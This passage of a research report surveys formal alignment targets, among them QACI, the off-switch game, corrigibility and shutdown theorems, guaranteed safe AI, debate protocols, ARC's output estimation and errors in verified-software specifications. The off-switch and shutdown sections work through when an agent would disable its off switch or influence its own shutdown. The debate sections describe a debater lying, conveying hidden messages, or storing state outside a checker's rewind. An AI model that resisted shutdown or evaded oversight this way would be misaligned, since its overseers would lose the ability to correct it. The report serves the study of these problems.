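The proposal cannot be used to rank two pieces of research. Spread, muddle and distance have no units or formulas, and Yudkowsky called them ad hoc. If two teams each wrote a program and said that it extrapolates volition, the proposal would give no test for deciding between them. Yudkowsky made the same point, noting that someone could say this of a program that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and interprets the movement of the leaves.

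He also thought that arguing about what the AI should want distracted from a harder technical problem, designing a framework for its goal that would not automatically lead to human extinction. By 2022 he was asking for much less. In *AGI Ruin* he wrote that he did not require provable alignment or a perfect match with human values, and that people were not on course even for an AI that would almost certainly not kill everyone.

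### QACI: asking a person a question that nobody asked

QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval) is the most complete attempt to turn extrapolated volition into mathematics. Tamsin Leake and Julia Persson developed it at Orthogonal, a small European nonprofit that expected significant progress in "months to years". They define mathematically what a particular person would have written if asked a particular question, and do not try to define human values.

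First, the person generates a very large random file, *q*, on a computer and looks at it. They have resolved that if they find a readable question there, they will spend about a week on it and save an answer. The file will be random noise, so they do nothing special. Later somebody launches an AI whose goal is a formula. The formula describes how the world would have gone if *q* had been a question *q*′, such as "return a good scoring of actions", and picks out the answer the person would have saved. It then treats this answer as mathematics that gives each possible action a score. The AI returns one action with the highest expected score it can find, and stops.

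The person's week comes before the launch, so the AI can't flatter or threaten them into a convenient answer. A week is a short time for working out what is good, but the answer may contain further calls to the same procedure. The person can in effect pass notes to other copies of themselves, each with their own week, and arrange the copies so that others notice if one goes wrong or has an accident. The characters in Leake's *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan* describe the scheme as an implementation of Yudkowsky's idea.

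The mathematical difficulty is to say which file is meant. A formula can't point at a laptop. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, start from all computable universes and search them for the file with a procedure called Loc. It considers pairs of programs, *f* and *g*. Program *f* takes a complete state of the world and splits it into the file *b* and everything else, *τ*. Program *g* puts the world back together with any other string *b*′ of the same length in the file's place. The pair has to work for every such string:

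*f*(*g*(*b*′, *τ*)) = (*b*′, *τ*).

Loc gives a pair more weight if its programs are simple and fast, and if the altered world shares more of its past with the original. Simplicity matters because the file is long and random, so a program that contained a copy of it would also be long, while one that reads it from the world can be short. For each pair, Loc also keeps only the states with the most weight in the period it is searching. This is meant to find the earliest match and ignore later copies.

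Two further files, *μ*₁ and *μ*₂, help identify our world. Leake and Persson suggest filling them with things like the AI's own code, a copy of Wikipedia and a language model. People create *μ*₁ before *q*, and *μ*₂ after *q* but before the launch.

The main formula uses a special notation for weighted sums. Written out in ordinary notation, with simplified symbols, it is:

Score(*a*) = Σ *W*(*u*) · *u*(*a*), summed over all scoring functions *u*,

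*W*(*u*) = Σ *P*(*α*) · *K*(*ξ*) · *L*₁(*γ*₁) · *L*₂(*γ*₂) · *L*₀(*γ*₀) · *N*(*u*), summed over all *α*, *ξ*, *γ*₁, *γ*₂ and *γ*₀ that put *q* before *μ*₂.

The symbols have these meanings:

- *a* is an action, written as a string of bits. It could be a command for a computer to run.
- *u* is a scoring function, which gives every action a number from 0 to 1. *W*(*u*) is its total weight.
- *α* is a hypothesis about how the universe began and what laws it follows, and *P*(*α*) is the weight of that hypothesis.
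- *ξ* is information that all the searches can share, such as how to read a certain laptop's memory from the physics. *K*(*ξ*) is larger when *ξ* is simpler.
- *γ*₁, *γ*₂ and *γ*₀ are ways of locating *μ*₁, *μ*₂ and *q*. Each is a function that takes a string and returns the state of the world with that string in the file's place. If it takes the original file, it returns the original world.
- *L*₁, *L*₂ and *L*₀ are the weights that Loc gives to those locations. The search for *μ*₁ covers the whole history of the universe, while the other two cover only what follows *μ*₁.
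- *N*(*u*) is the share of the person's possible answers that evaluate to *u*. It depends on *α*, *ξ* and *γ*₀.

To find *N*(*u*), start with *γ*₀(*q*′), the world in which the file held the question. Loc searches the futures of that world for answer files. For each possible text *π*, it looks for

hash(*π*, *q*′) followed by *π*,

where the hash is a long string computed from the answer and the question, and serves as a signature. Computing it must be affordable for people but too expensive for the AI, or for the programs *f* and *g*, so that none of them can forge an answer. Add up the weights of all the answers that evaluate to *u*, divide by the total for all scoring functions, and the result is *N*(*u*). Because of the division, a hypothesis loses no weight merely because its answer is hard to find.

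As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are two actions, *a* and *b*, and the search finds two candidate locations for the file. The intended location has weight 0.8, and the person's answer there scores *a* at 0.9 and *b* at 0.2. The mistaken location has weight 0.2, and its "answer" scores *a* at 0 and *b* at 1. Then Score(*a*) = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and Score(*b*) = 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.36, so the AI chooses *a*. If the intended location had weight 0.4 and the mistaken one 0.6, *a* would score 0.36 and *b* would score 0.68, so the AI would choose *b*.

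Leake hopes accidental mistakes will mostly cancel out as noise, and worries more about deliberate deception. Another superintelligence could fill its part of the universe with forged files to take control of the search. Leake's list of open problems includes whether alien superintelligences could do this, and what happens if somebody launches a dangerous AI during the imagined week. Leake also marks the formula's averaging step with a symbol that means "maybe define this way, but i'm not sure", and gives a bargaining rule designed to resist threats as an alternative.

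In principle, QACI can rank any two pieces of alignment research, including conceptual work that contains no theorem. Its formula scores actions, and an action is just a string of bits, so it can score both "adopt the method in report 1" and "adopt the method in report 2" and rank the reports by those scores. It also needs no definition of diamond, happiness or a person, because it only has to locate a file. But nobody knows how to calculate the scores or even put useful bounds on them. By late 2026, Orthogonal's programme had produced definitions and a list of open problems. It had not produced a proof that the formula locates the intended file, or an AI built to pursue the goal.

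### PreDCA, MetaEthical.AI and a formal statement of alignment

Leake took several ideas from PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), a proposal by the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy. As Leake summarises it, the AI first works out where it is among all possible worlds. It then looks for its "precursor", an agent that had a large causal influence on it. It applies criteria meant to ensure that this agent is the intended user and not, for example, a nearby fly or evolution. Finally, it infers the precursor's utility function and maximises it.

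PreDCA therefore needs a mathematical account of what an agent is and how to read its values. QACI avoids this need by looking for a file. A correct account would yield a utility function for the inequality at the start of this section, but a grader would still have to predict what each method leads to. Kosoy later renamed PreDCA "physicalist superimitation" and has continued the wider research programme behind it, a mathematical theory of learning and agency. Theorems from that programme can be ranked by their assumptions and conclusions, like any others, even if no one ever computes a user's utility function.

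June Ku's MetaEthical.AI defines a person's values in terms of their brain. It assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world, including human brains. For each brain, the definition selects the decision procedure that best matches and compresses what the brain does, and reads the person's beliefs and values from that procedure. It also looks for the standards by which people revise their own values, and works out which values those standards would ultimately lead to. Ku wrote the definition as a program, so a computer can check that its parts fit together. But nobody has the brain model it takes as input, so no one can apply it to an actual person, let alone to a research report.

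Gordon Worley aimed more directly at something a grader could use. In his series of posts, *Formal Alignment*, he tried to define alignment precisely enough that people could verify mathematically whether a proposed mechanism would achieve it, which is the pass mark described earlier in this report. The series has not led to a test that researchers apply to new methods.

### Can a goal be useful if nobody can compute it?

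People usually object first that no computer could evaluate QACI. The formula sums over every possible universe and every suitable pair of programs, and evaluating it requires running each universe from its beginning until the person is at their desk.

Leake replies that people already answer questions of this kind. One character in the dialogue asks whether another, Shinji, is more likely to be thinking about his father or about the pope's uncle. Computing the answer from the start of the universe would be hopeless, but anyone who knows Shinji can make a good guess. A superintelligence could guess much better and ask people if it needed to.

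*The formal goal is a pointer*, a post from April 2024, generalizes the argument. It claims that a powerful AI will learn what people value anyway, as part of learning how the world works. To align it, people need a goal that refers unambiguously to those values, not a written account of them, and the AI can work out the rest using any shortcut. One commenter compares such a goal to the phrase "the contents of the box I see in front of me", which refers to something definite even if the speaker doesn't know what is in the box.

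This is a good answer to the objection for an AI that already pursues the formula. Such an AI only needs to choose the action with the best expected score given what it knows. It doesn't need a proof, and nobody else has to agree with its estimate. Whether a trained model would adopt such a goal is a separate problem.

An AI trying to maximise the score can act on its own estimates, for example that report 1 would score 0.7 and report 2 would score 0.4. People grading the reports can't use those estimates without relying on the AI's judgement, and they wanted a formal goal because they could not rely on the judgement of the AI systems doing the research. To rank report 1 above report 2 without that judgement, they need a proof that the lowest possible score for report 1 is higher than the highest possible score for report 2. Bounds of 0.2 to 0.9 for report 1 and 0.1 to 0.8 for report 2 would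 not be enough, because the ranges overlap.

People can sometimes prove bounds on something uncomputable. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and no algorithm can calculate it for every string. Anyone can prove an upper bound by writing a program that prints the string and counting the program's length. But Gregory Chaitin proved in the 1970s that every sound formal system of the usual kind has a limit that it can't prove any particular string's complexity exceeds, although the complexity of all but finitely many strings does exceed it. So people can often show that a string is simple, but they can't show that a very complex string is more complex than another. QACI's weights depend on a similar notion of simplicity, and its score also depends on what a person would think.

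People can learn to trust predictions that have a good record, such as weather forecasts, but nobody can observe the imagined week to check the AI's guess. The nearest substitute is to give a real person both reports, let them think for seven days and ask which is better. That would be a sensible experiment, but it would still be expert judgement, with all the weaknesses on fuzzy tasks that made people look for a formal standard.

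The diamond goal works better for ranking designs, because the amount of diamond doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. In a toy universe with known laws, a mathematician might prove that one design makes at least a million units of diamond and another at most a thousand. A definition that picks out the right answer doesn't allow such a ranking unless it is also simple enough to reason about.

### Complicated values and people who may not agree

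Many people doubt that mathematics can express what they care about. Much of moral judgement seems to work by recognising cases, as people recognise faces, and no short formula reproduces it. Defenders of QACI can reply that its formula only has to identify a person who holds the values, not describe the values themselves.

The reply meets the objection but makes validation harder. Nobody can see what the formula recommends by reading it, so people have to check every part of the directions, including the physics, the search, the signature and the conditions of the week. Readers struggled with the proposal. One made flashcards to help people learn the definitions, and another complained that the cryptographic signature had no visible purpose. Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist who works on verified software, has warned that complex specifications are dangerous, and this one is complex even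 though it leaves out most of what its authors wanted to specify. Checking the question, as Miranda proposes, would be far harder here than for Fermat's Last Theorem.

The pointer also has to pick out a particular person, and the choice may matter a great deal. A commenter on *The formal goal is a pointer* asked whether the plan would have worked with Mao Zedong or Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive convicted of fraud. The post's writer was 60% confident that these two and nearly everyone else would converge on almost the same values if they were rational enough and made decisions well enough, but conceded that the choice of person would be a huge problem if this was wrong. The commenter was uneasy about extrapolating even their own values, since a person who has just gained control of the universe may not want what they wanted before. They would rather have the AI point to a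 social process that most people have good reason to trust.

Other critics reject the expectation of agreement altogether. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) grants that caution about AI is wise but does not find coherent extrapolated volition a useful way to frame the problem. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) argues that much alignment thinking assumes, roughly, that people who reasoned well enough would end up agreeing. The paper calls this assumption the "Axiom of Rational Convergence" and proposes doing without it. It borrows the philosopher Richard Rorty's image of moral progress as sewing together a large quilt of many colours, and sees no single human volition for an AI to discover.

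Neither side has proved its case, and under Yudkowsky's proposal the AI is supposed to stop if people don't converge. If people disagree, a grader has no single *U* to use. Averaging people's scores doesn't solve this. Suppose Alice scores two reports at 0.6 and 0.4, while Bob scores them at 0 and 1. The averages are 0.3 and 0.7, so the report Bob prefers comes out ahead because he used more of the scale. Leake lists limiting extreme scores as one of the ideas still to be explored.

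A more cautious grader could adopt the rule of ranking one report above another only if the first scores higher by everyone's extrapolated values. This would leave many pairs unranked. People may never agree on which of two methods is better if the resulting AIs differ mainly in how they treat religious schooling. They are much more likely to agree if one method produces an AI that stops when told to and the other produces an AI that resists, so a grader could rank those methods without knowing the rest of what anyone values. Yudkowsky's proposal similarly requires less agreement to rule out a narrow range of futures than to steer humanity into one.

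## Formal definitions of limited safety properties

A rule that an AI must stop when told to is much easier to state than a person's values, and several research groups are already working on limited properties like this.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a robot that tries to do what a person wants would leave its own off switch working. The robot is considering an action whose value to the person is *U*. The person can judge *U*, but the robot only has beliefs about how likely each value is. It has three options:

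- Act at once, which gives the person *U*. Disabling the switch is one way to do this.
- Switch itself off, which gives 0.
- Propose the action and wait. The person then either allows it, which gives *U*, or presses the switch, which gives 0.

Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. A person who never makes mistakes allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so waiting for the person's decision is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. The robot does better by leaving the switch alone.

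The paper's main theorem covers any beliefs the robot might have:

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

The left side is the value of waiting for someone who always decides correctly. The right side is the value of acting at once or switching off, whichever is better. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative.

Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*. They allow the good action with probability 1 − *e* and the bad one with probability *e*, so waiting is worth

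0.6(1 − *e*) − 0.4*e* = 0.6 − *e*.

When *e* reaches 0.4, waiting is worth 0.2, the same as acting at once. Above 0.4, the robot expects to serve the person better by disabling the switch.

More generally, if the robot thinks the action is good with probability *p*, and *p* is at least one half, it defers only if the person's error rate *e* is below 1 − *p*, meaning it expects the person to make fewer mistakes than it would. A robot that is 99% sure defers only to someone who errs less than 1% of the time. Sometimes people would want a robot not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch.

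Their own model of human error does not use a fixed *e*. They assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, with an error rate of

1 / (1 + exp(|*U*| / *β*)),

where a larger *β* means a less reliable person. If *β* is about 2.47, the person errs 40% of the time when the stakes are 1 but only 1.7% of the time when they are 10. Take a robot that is 95% sure of an action worth +10 or −10. It would defer to this person, but not to someone who errs 40% of the time whatever the stakes. Two researchers could therefore prove opposite results about the same robot, and both proofs could be correct.

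*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. That would help a grader who had measured how people behave. But the robot acts on its own beliefs, which may be wrong. Suppose a good action is worth 1, a bad one −1, and being switched off 0. The robot is 99% sure that each action is good, but only 60% are, and the person errs 5% of the time. The robot expects 0.98 from acting and 0.94 from waiting, so it acts. Acting actually yields 0.2 on average, and waiting would yield 0.55.

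The theorem can therefore be used to grade a design only relative to assumptions about people and the robot's beliefs. An AI-written report could prove that its agent never disables the switch by assuming that the user never makes mistakes. A grader would have to ask for the highest user error rate at which the proof still holds, and then find out how often real users err.

### Shutdown conditions that expose failed proposals

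A year earlier, Nate Soares and three colleagues had approached the problem from the other direction in a paper called *Corrigibility*. They started with an agent that has an ordinary goal and tried to change its utility function so that it would also accept being shut down. They wanted the new function to meet several conditions:

- The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent the press.
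- It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone to press it.
- Any new systems it builds also obey the button.
- Until someone presses the button, it pursues its ordinary goal.

One proposal is to compensate the agent for being shut down. Suppose the agent expects to achieve 10 units of its goal if it keeps running and 0 if it stops. Its designers add 10 to the value of stopping, so it gains nothing by blocking the shutdown button or pressing it. But it also has no reason to keep the button working. If maintaining the button's wire lowers its score by 0.01, the agent scores 9.99 with the wire and 10 without it, so it lets the wire fail. Because it is indifferent to shutdown, it also has no reason to make its successors obey the button. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarise the result by saying that Soares's group could at best make the agent indifferent.

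No proposal in the paper met all the conditions, but they were still useful as a formal goal because people could use them to find counterexamples, which revealed specific faults in plausible ideas before anyone built them.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley later proved more general theorems in *The Shutdown Problem*. They show that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the shutdown button being pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so. The more patient the agent, the more it will give up.

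A simple case shows part of the difficulty. Suppose an agent prefers making ten chairs by Friday to making nine, and can rank any two outcomes or call them equally good. Being shut down on Monday can't be exactly as good as both nine chairs and ten, so in at least one of these cases the agent has a reason to influence whether the shutdown button is pressed. Thornley suggests dropping the requirement that the agent can rank every pair of outcomes. The agent would still prefer ten chairs to nine, but would have no preference between outcomes in which it runs for different lengths of time.

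Anyone grading a new shutdown proposal can ask which of Thornley's conditions it gives up. If it gives up none of them but is still supposed to produce an agent that doesn't try to influence whether the shutdown button is pressed, there is a mistake somewhere. Identifying a condition that it gives up doesn't show that the proposal works, because developers would still have to train a real model to have the preferences it describes.

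Such checks can also be automated only up to a point. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a system will ever do something bad, even with an oversight method such as debate. People can still prove that particular systems are safe, just as they can prove that particular programs finish running. A grader could reasonably make designers responsible for building systems simple enough for such a proof.

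### Guaranteed safe AI

Shutdown is a safeguard for when something has gone wrong. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues want developers to show in advance that harm is unlikely. They think testing alone cannot give enough confidence, and point out that users got around ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its release, even though OpenAI had evaluated it for months.

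Their approach has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a certificate, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification in the world model. The strongest kind of guarantee is a proof that the AI always meets it. A more realistic one is an upper bound on risk:

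P(harm | *M*) ≤ *ε*,

where *M* is the world model and *ε* is the level of risk that people have agreed to accept. Dalrymple and colleagues would also allow an estimate that approaches such a bound as the verifier uses more computing power. They want society to set the acceptable risk by collective deliberation, and they require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification.

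To see how a certificate can work, imagine a drone hovering five metres from a wall. In the world model, it moves one metre away from the wall each second with probability 0.8, and one metre towards it with probability 0.2. Define *V*(*k*) = 4⁻ᵏ when the drone is *k* metres from the wall, so that *V* is 1 on impact. One second later, the average value of *V* will be

0.8 × 4⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ + 0.2 × 4⁻⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ = 0.2 × 4⁻ᵏ + 0.8 × 4⁻ᵏ = 4⁻ᵏ,

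the same as it is now. By a standard theorem about functions whose average never rises, the chance that the drone ever hits the wall is at most the starting value of *V*. That is 4⁻⁵, or about 0.1%. An AI might have to search for a long time to find a function like *V* for a complicated system, but checking one is much easier.

If the wind is stronger than the model assumes, and the drone moves towards the wall with probability 0.4, its chance of hitting the wall is (2/3)⁵, or about 13%. A grader can use the certificate to compare two controllers in the same world model, but not to show that the model is right.

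Specifications are harder to write for AI systems with broader tasks than flying a drone. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest requiring that an AI never act in a way that could plausibly cause harm to a person. This rule needs formal definitions of harm and causation, and theorists have proposed some. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest using several specifications at once when no single one is adequate.

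### What Safeguarded AI has produced

The main programme funding this approach is Safeguarded AI, run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) with £59 million. David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. He hoped this would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does.

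The programme has since changed a great deal. In an interview in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had cancelled an £18 million plan for a new machine-learning team because general AI models were improving so fast that he expected them to gain most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA then dropped its planned second round of work on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. It wrote on its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, that AI progress had falsified its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Nora Ammann took over as director and judged in the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

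Most of the published results so far are languages, models and tools. A project notebook hosted by Ink & Switch presents a language for modelling systems that mix chance, continuous change and discrete events, with examples including a truck fleet and a semiconductor factory. It also describes alifib, an experimental proof assistant whose programs are diagrams. Another team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. The theory teams aim to produce a single dissertation-length definition of the programme's languages. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists several of their projects as closed, including Vanessa Kosoy's on the learning theory of AI safety.

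ARIA is now inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, in eight-week cycles, while a separate team tries to break it. ARIA has not yet announced the winners of an earlier cybersecurity call. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

This work could make computer systems much safer, but it no longer addresses how to grade alignment research. A proof about an AI-written firewall can be used to grade the firewall, but it provides little evidence about the AI's goals or whether its training method was good.

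The tools could still help with grading. Ammann expects that as AI systems produce more of the proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, so part of the programme aims to help people audit these, for example by showing them edge cases and hidden assumptions. How much AI can contribute may still depend on how reliable and well aligned it is, which Ammann lists as an open question.

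### Theorems about debate

In a debate between two AIs, a person judges the small point that decides the dispute. Theorists usually treat the person as an *oracle*, a function that returns yes or no to any question, and ask what the debate can settle with a limited number of questions.

Obfuscated arguments had stalled this work. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoided them for claims that people can break into parts so that small errors in the parts don't change the answer. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), Li, Xun and colleagues found a simpler set of rules for the same class of problems.

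In the main example, an AI called Alice defends a statistical assumption. Everyone agrees to accept the assumption if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice claims that 66 meet both conditions. If the assumption should be rejected, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of Alice's 66 claims are false. A second AI, Bob, picks one of the 66 claims at random and has at least a 26% chance of picking a false one. Ten random picks would miss every false claim about 5% of the time.

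But if Alice had claimed exactly 50 papers, one false paper could change the result, so Bob would have to check all 50. The rules therefore let Bob win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to errors in its parts.

Li and colleagues measure this with the fractional block sensitivity, *ρ*, which is about 4 when Alice claims 66 papers and 50 when she claims 50 papers. Bob can always choose so that he has at least a 1/*ρ* chance of finding a false part. Alice then has to defend that part by breaking it up further. After *d* rounds, a person judges the one small claim that remains, and Bob has caught a lie with probability at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ.

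With *ρ* = 4 and three rounds, that probability is 1 in 64. Repeating the debate about 300 times, with one human judgement in each debate, would catch a lie 99% of the time. If Alice divides each claim into 99 parts, checking everything would take 99³ judgements, or nearly a million.

According to the theorem, if Alice's claim is true, she can win whatever Bob does, and if it is false, Bob can win with overwhelming probability whatever she does. Someone who asked AI systems for a better protocol would want a proof of both statements, along with a limit on the number of human judgements. A proof checker could then compare the new result with the existing theorem.

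Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it uses human judgement only as an oracle. Like Thornley's theorems, this result gives graders a quick test. If an AI-written paper reports a protocol that does much better, the paper either contains an error or relies on additional information about how people judge. Resolution plans to look for obstacles like this as well as for methods that work.

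Excluding sensitive arguments can rule out correct ones. A chain of 50 steps that must all be right has a *ρ* of 50, even if every step is true. An honest Alice might have no argument with a lower *ρ* for a true claim about safety, and would lose under a strict limit. For their earlier protocol, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras showed that instability reduces usefulness but not safety, because an honest opponent can still defeat a false argument. Instability would therefore keep people from establishing some true claims without leading them to accept false ones.

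Debate also relies on at least one of the AIs arguing honestly. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) removes this assumption for calculations whose answer stays the same when a small share of the human judgements change. The checker saves the state of a single AI and returns to it before each question, so the AI can't adjust its answers to fit earlier ones. In a test based on recognising handwritten digits, a calculation used up to 67 million judgements from a small image classifier, and the checker needed to look at only about 80. The test was easy, as Guan and colleagues acknowledge, because the calculation was just a majority vote, which the checker could have estimated by sampling without the AI's help. The guarantee fails if the AI can store information somewhere that the checker does not rewind.

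None of these theorems shows that the oracle is right. On a fuzzy task that is hard to supervise, the person may misjudge the final point, and the debate then reaches the wrong verdict even if the debaters follow every rule. People also have to agree on how to combine the parts. For example, accepting a claim because most of the papers support it would be a poor rule for ten papers on scheming that all depend on the same theory. Even a correct verdict does not make the whole exchange safe. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can choose among winning arguments to convey something else to the judge. Finally, the theorems are about ideal players, and developers would still need to train networks that play this way.

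### Estimating what a network will do without running it

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, wants to use a neural network's internals to estimate how often the network would cause a catastrophe. A failure that happens once in a billion uses would almost certainly not show up in a million tests.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) introduced the matching sampling principle, the conjecture that for any type of network and any level of precision, there is a "mechanistic" way to estimate the network's average output that does at least as well as random sampling with the same amount of computing. The estimate only has to do this well on average over networks with random weights.

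A single artificial neuron shows why this could be possible. Suppose the neuron outputs its input when the input is positive and 0 otherwise, and its inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from running the neuron on 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.006, while the formula gives the exact average without running the neuron.

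In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) extended this to simple networks with many layers of *n* neurons each. Their algorithm describes the spread of activity in one layer using its averages, how pairs of neurons vary together, and finer corrections. From this it calculates a similar description of the next layer, and repeats the process until it reaches the output.

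Running such a network once takes about *n*² steps, and sampling needs about 1/*ε*² runs to get the typical error down to *ε*, so sampling takes about *n*²/*ε*² steps in total. Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm takes about *n*/*ε*² steps when *ε* is no larger than about 1/*n*, which is *n* times faster, apart from constant factors. In experiments with 256 neurons per layer, it sometimes outperformed sampling by a factor of more than 100, and its advantage grew as the events became rarer.

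This is a precise target for automated research. An AI system could propose an algorithm for another kind of network and prove limits on the algorithm's error and running time. ARC has studied several other problems, including counting the solutions to random 3-SAT puzzles. It has also launched a public contest, announced on its blog, to improve on its algorithms for random networks.

The word "mechanistic" is harder to define, and one of ARC's researchers admits in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that it has no clear definition. The rough rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. For example, the task might be to estimate the average score of all the numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion), where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. If someone checks 1,000 numbers and 520 score +1, the total for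 those numbers is 40. A sampler would estimate the average over all the numbers as 40/1,000. A mechanistic estimator would start by assuming that the scores cancel out and correct only for the numbers it had checked, giving 40/2³⁰, or almost zero.

The missing definition of "mechanistic" matters for grading. Without that word, the principle is trivially true because sampling matches itself, and an AI system could satisfy it with an algorithm that does disguised sampling. A proof that an algorithm beats sampling, like the one by Wu and colleagues, doesn't have this weakness. But a grader would still have to judge how the algorithm worked to know whether it could detect a deceptive model.

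The existing theorems also cover only untrained networks. Training builds structure into the weights, and ARC hopes to detect that structure as it forms and feed it into the estimator. The researcher writes that ARC does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial problem of this kind, and would regard continued failure on simple examples as a serious warning. ARC would also have to describe real users' inputs, which don't follow a bell curve.

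Even with an excellent estimator, ARC's plan requires a mathematical function that scores a model's outputs, or the resulting states of the world, as better or worse. The function could be far too slow to run, but somebody would have to write it down. The researcher calls writing it the most neglected part of ARC's agenda. In one modest version, the AI would help users stay safe and learn about the world, and leave the hard questions to their future selves. ARC has not yet worked out how to train a model to do this.

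## When the specification is wrong: evidence from verified software

Nobody has yet built an advanced AI with a formally defined goal, so there is no record of how often people get such goals wrong. But engineers have written formal specifications for software for decades. Researchers have checked some of these specifications and found a worrying number of them wrong, even though most describe things far simpler than a well-aligned AI, such as a list or a region of memory.

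### Four kinds of error

Many specifications have the form "whenever *A* holds, the result satisfies *B*". They can fail to match what their writers wanted in four main ways:

- A specification is too weak if *B* accepts results that the writers would reject. The rule that a sorted list must be in order had this fault, since it let a program return [1, 2, 3] every time.
- It is vacuously true if *A* never holds, as with the stop button under the welded cover.
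- It is contradictory if *A* allows some input for which no result can satisfy *B*.
- It is precise about the wrong thing if *B* is an exact description of some other property.

Weak and vacuous specifications let bad systems pass. A contradictory specification fails every system. People are more likely to notice this error because they keep failing to find a proof. If the assumptions contradict each other, though, *A* can never hold, and every system passes. A specification about the wrong thing may pass bad systems and fail good ones.

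### Errors in Amazon's specifications

Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud-computing business, maintains a library of basic C code called aws-c-common. AWS builds other software on it, including an encryption library. AWS engineers wrote 169 "unit proofs" for aws-c-common, and these proofs cover more than 20,000 lines of code.

A unit proof, like an ordinary software test, sets up some data, calls one function and checks the result. An ordinary test tries a few inputs, while a unit proof uses a tool called CBMC to search for any input, up to a size limit, that meets the stated assumptions and fails one of the checks. The engineers write the assumptions and checks in C, the language of the library itself, so that other programmers can read them.

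Priya, Zhou and colleagues re-examined these proofs in *Verifying Verified Code* (2021). They spent a year moving all 169 to a second tool, SeaHorn, and most of them to two other tools. They found no new bugs in the library, but found several errors in its specifications, some at least two years old.

One specification, the definition of a valid byte buffer, was too weak. A byte buffer is a piece of memory with two numbers attached: a capacity (how many bytes it has room for) and a length (how many it holds now). The definition required only enough memory for the length, when it should have required enough for the capacity. A buffer with a capacity of 100 bytes, a length of zero and no memory therefore counted as valid. AWS's unit tests used the same definition and never exposed the mistake, because every correct buffer also satisfies the weaker condition.

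Another specification was vacuous. In a simplified version of the code, a check should have run if a number *a* was either less than *b* − 5 or at least *b* + 5, but the condition used "and" instead of "or". If *b* is 10, the check runs only when *a* is both below 5 and at least 15, so it never runs and can never fail.

A third specification precisely stated the wrong condition. It was for a function that multiplies two whole numbers and reports an error if the product is too large to store, but the specification tested whether their sum was too large. If the largest number a computer can store is 255, then 16 × 16 = 256 is too large, but 16 + 16 = 32 is not. The proof had passed because it tried only zero and the largest possible value for the first number, and the wrong test happens to give the right result for both. The engineers had restricted the values because CBMC took too long on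 the full range. SeaHorn could handle the full range, so Priya and colleagues removed the restriction and found a counterexample.

AWS then corrected the specification, but arguably created a new problem. Under CBMC, the library replaces its own multiplication routine with CBMC's built-in overflow test, so the corrected proof compares that test with itself and provides no evidence about the code that customers run.

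The engineers had also used simplified stand-ins for some functions to make the proofs faster. One stand-in deleted an item from a table but did not reduce the table's item count. When Priya and colleagues used the real function, the count could fall below zero. The proof had allowed a table to start with more items than its count showed, and the faulty stand-in had hidden this.

AWS's main safeguards against such errors were code review and code coverage, a record of the lines that run during a check. Coverage couldn't reveal the errors in the buffer and multiplication specifications, because a line can run and still express the wrong condition. The coverage report did list the vacuous check as never having run, but people seem to have overlooked this. Lines can go unused for harmless reasons, so it isn't obvious how much coverage is enough.

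Vacuity detection is a more specific test of whether any run that meets the assumptions can reach a given check. One way to do this is to replace the check with a statement that is always false. If the proof still succeeds, no such run reaches that point. Priya and colleagues found the "and" error directly with this method.

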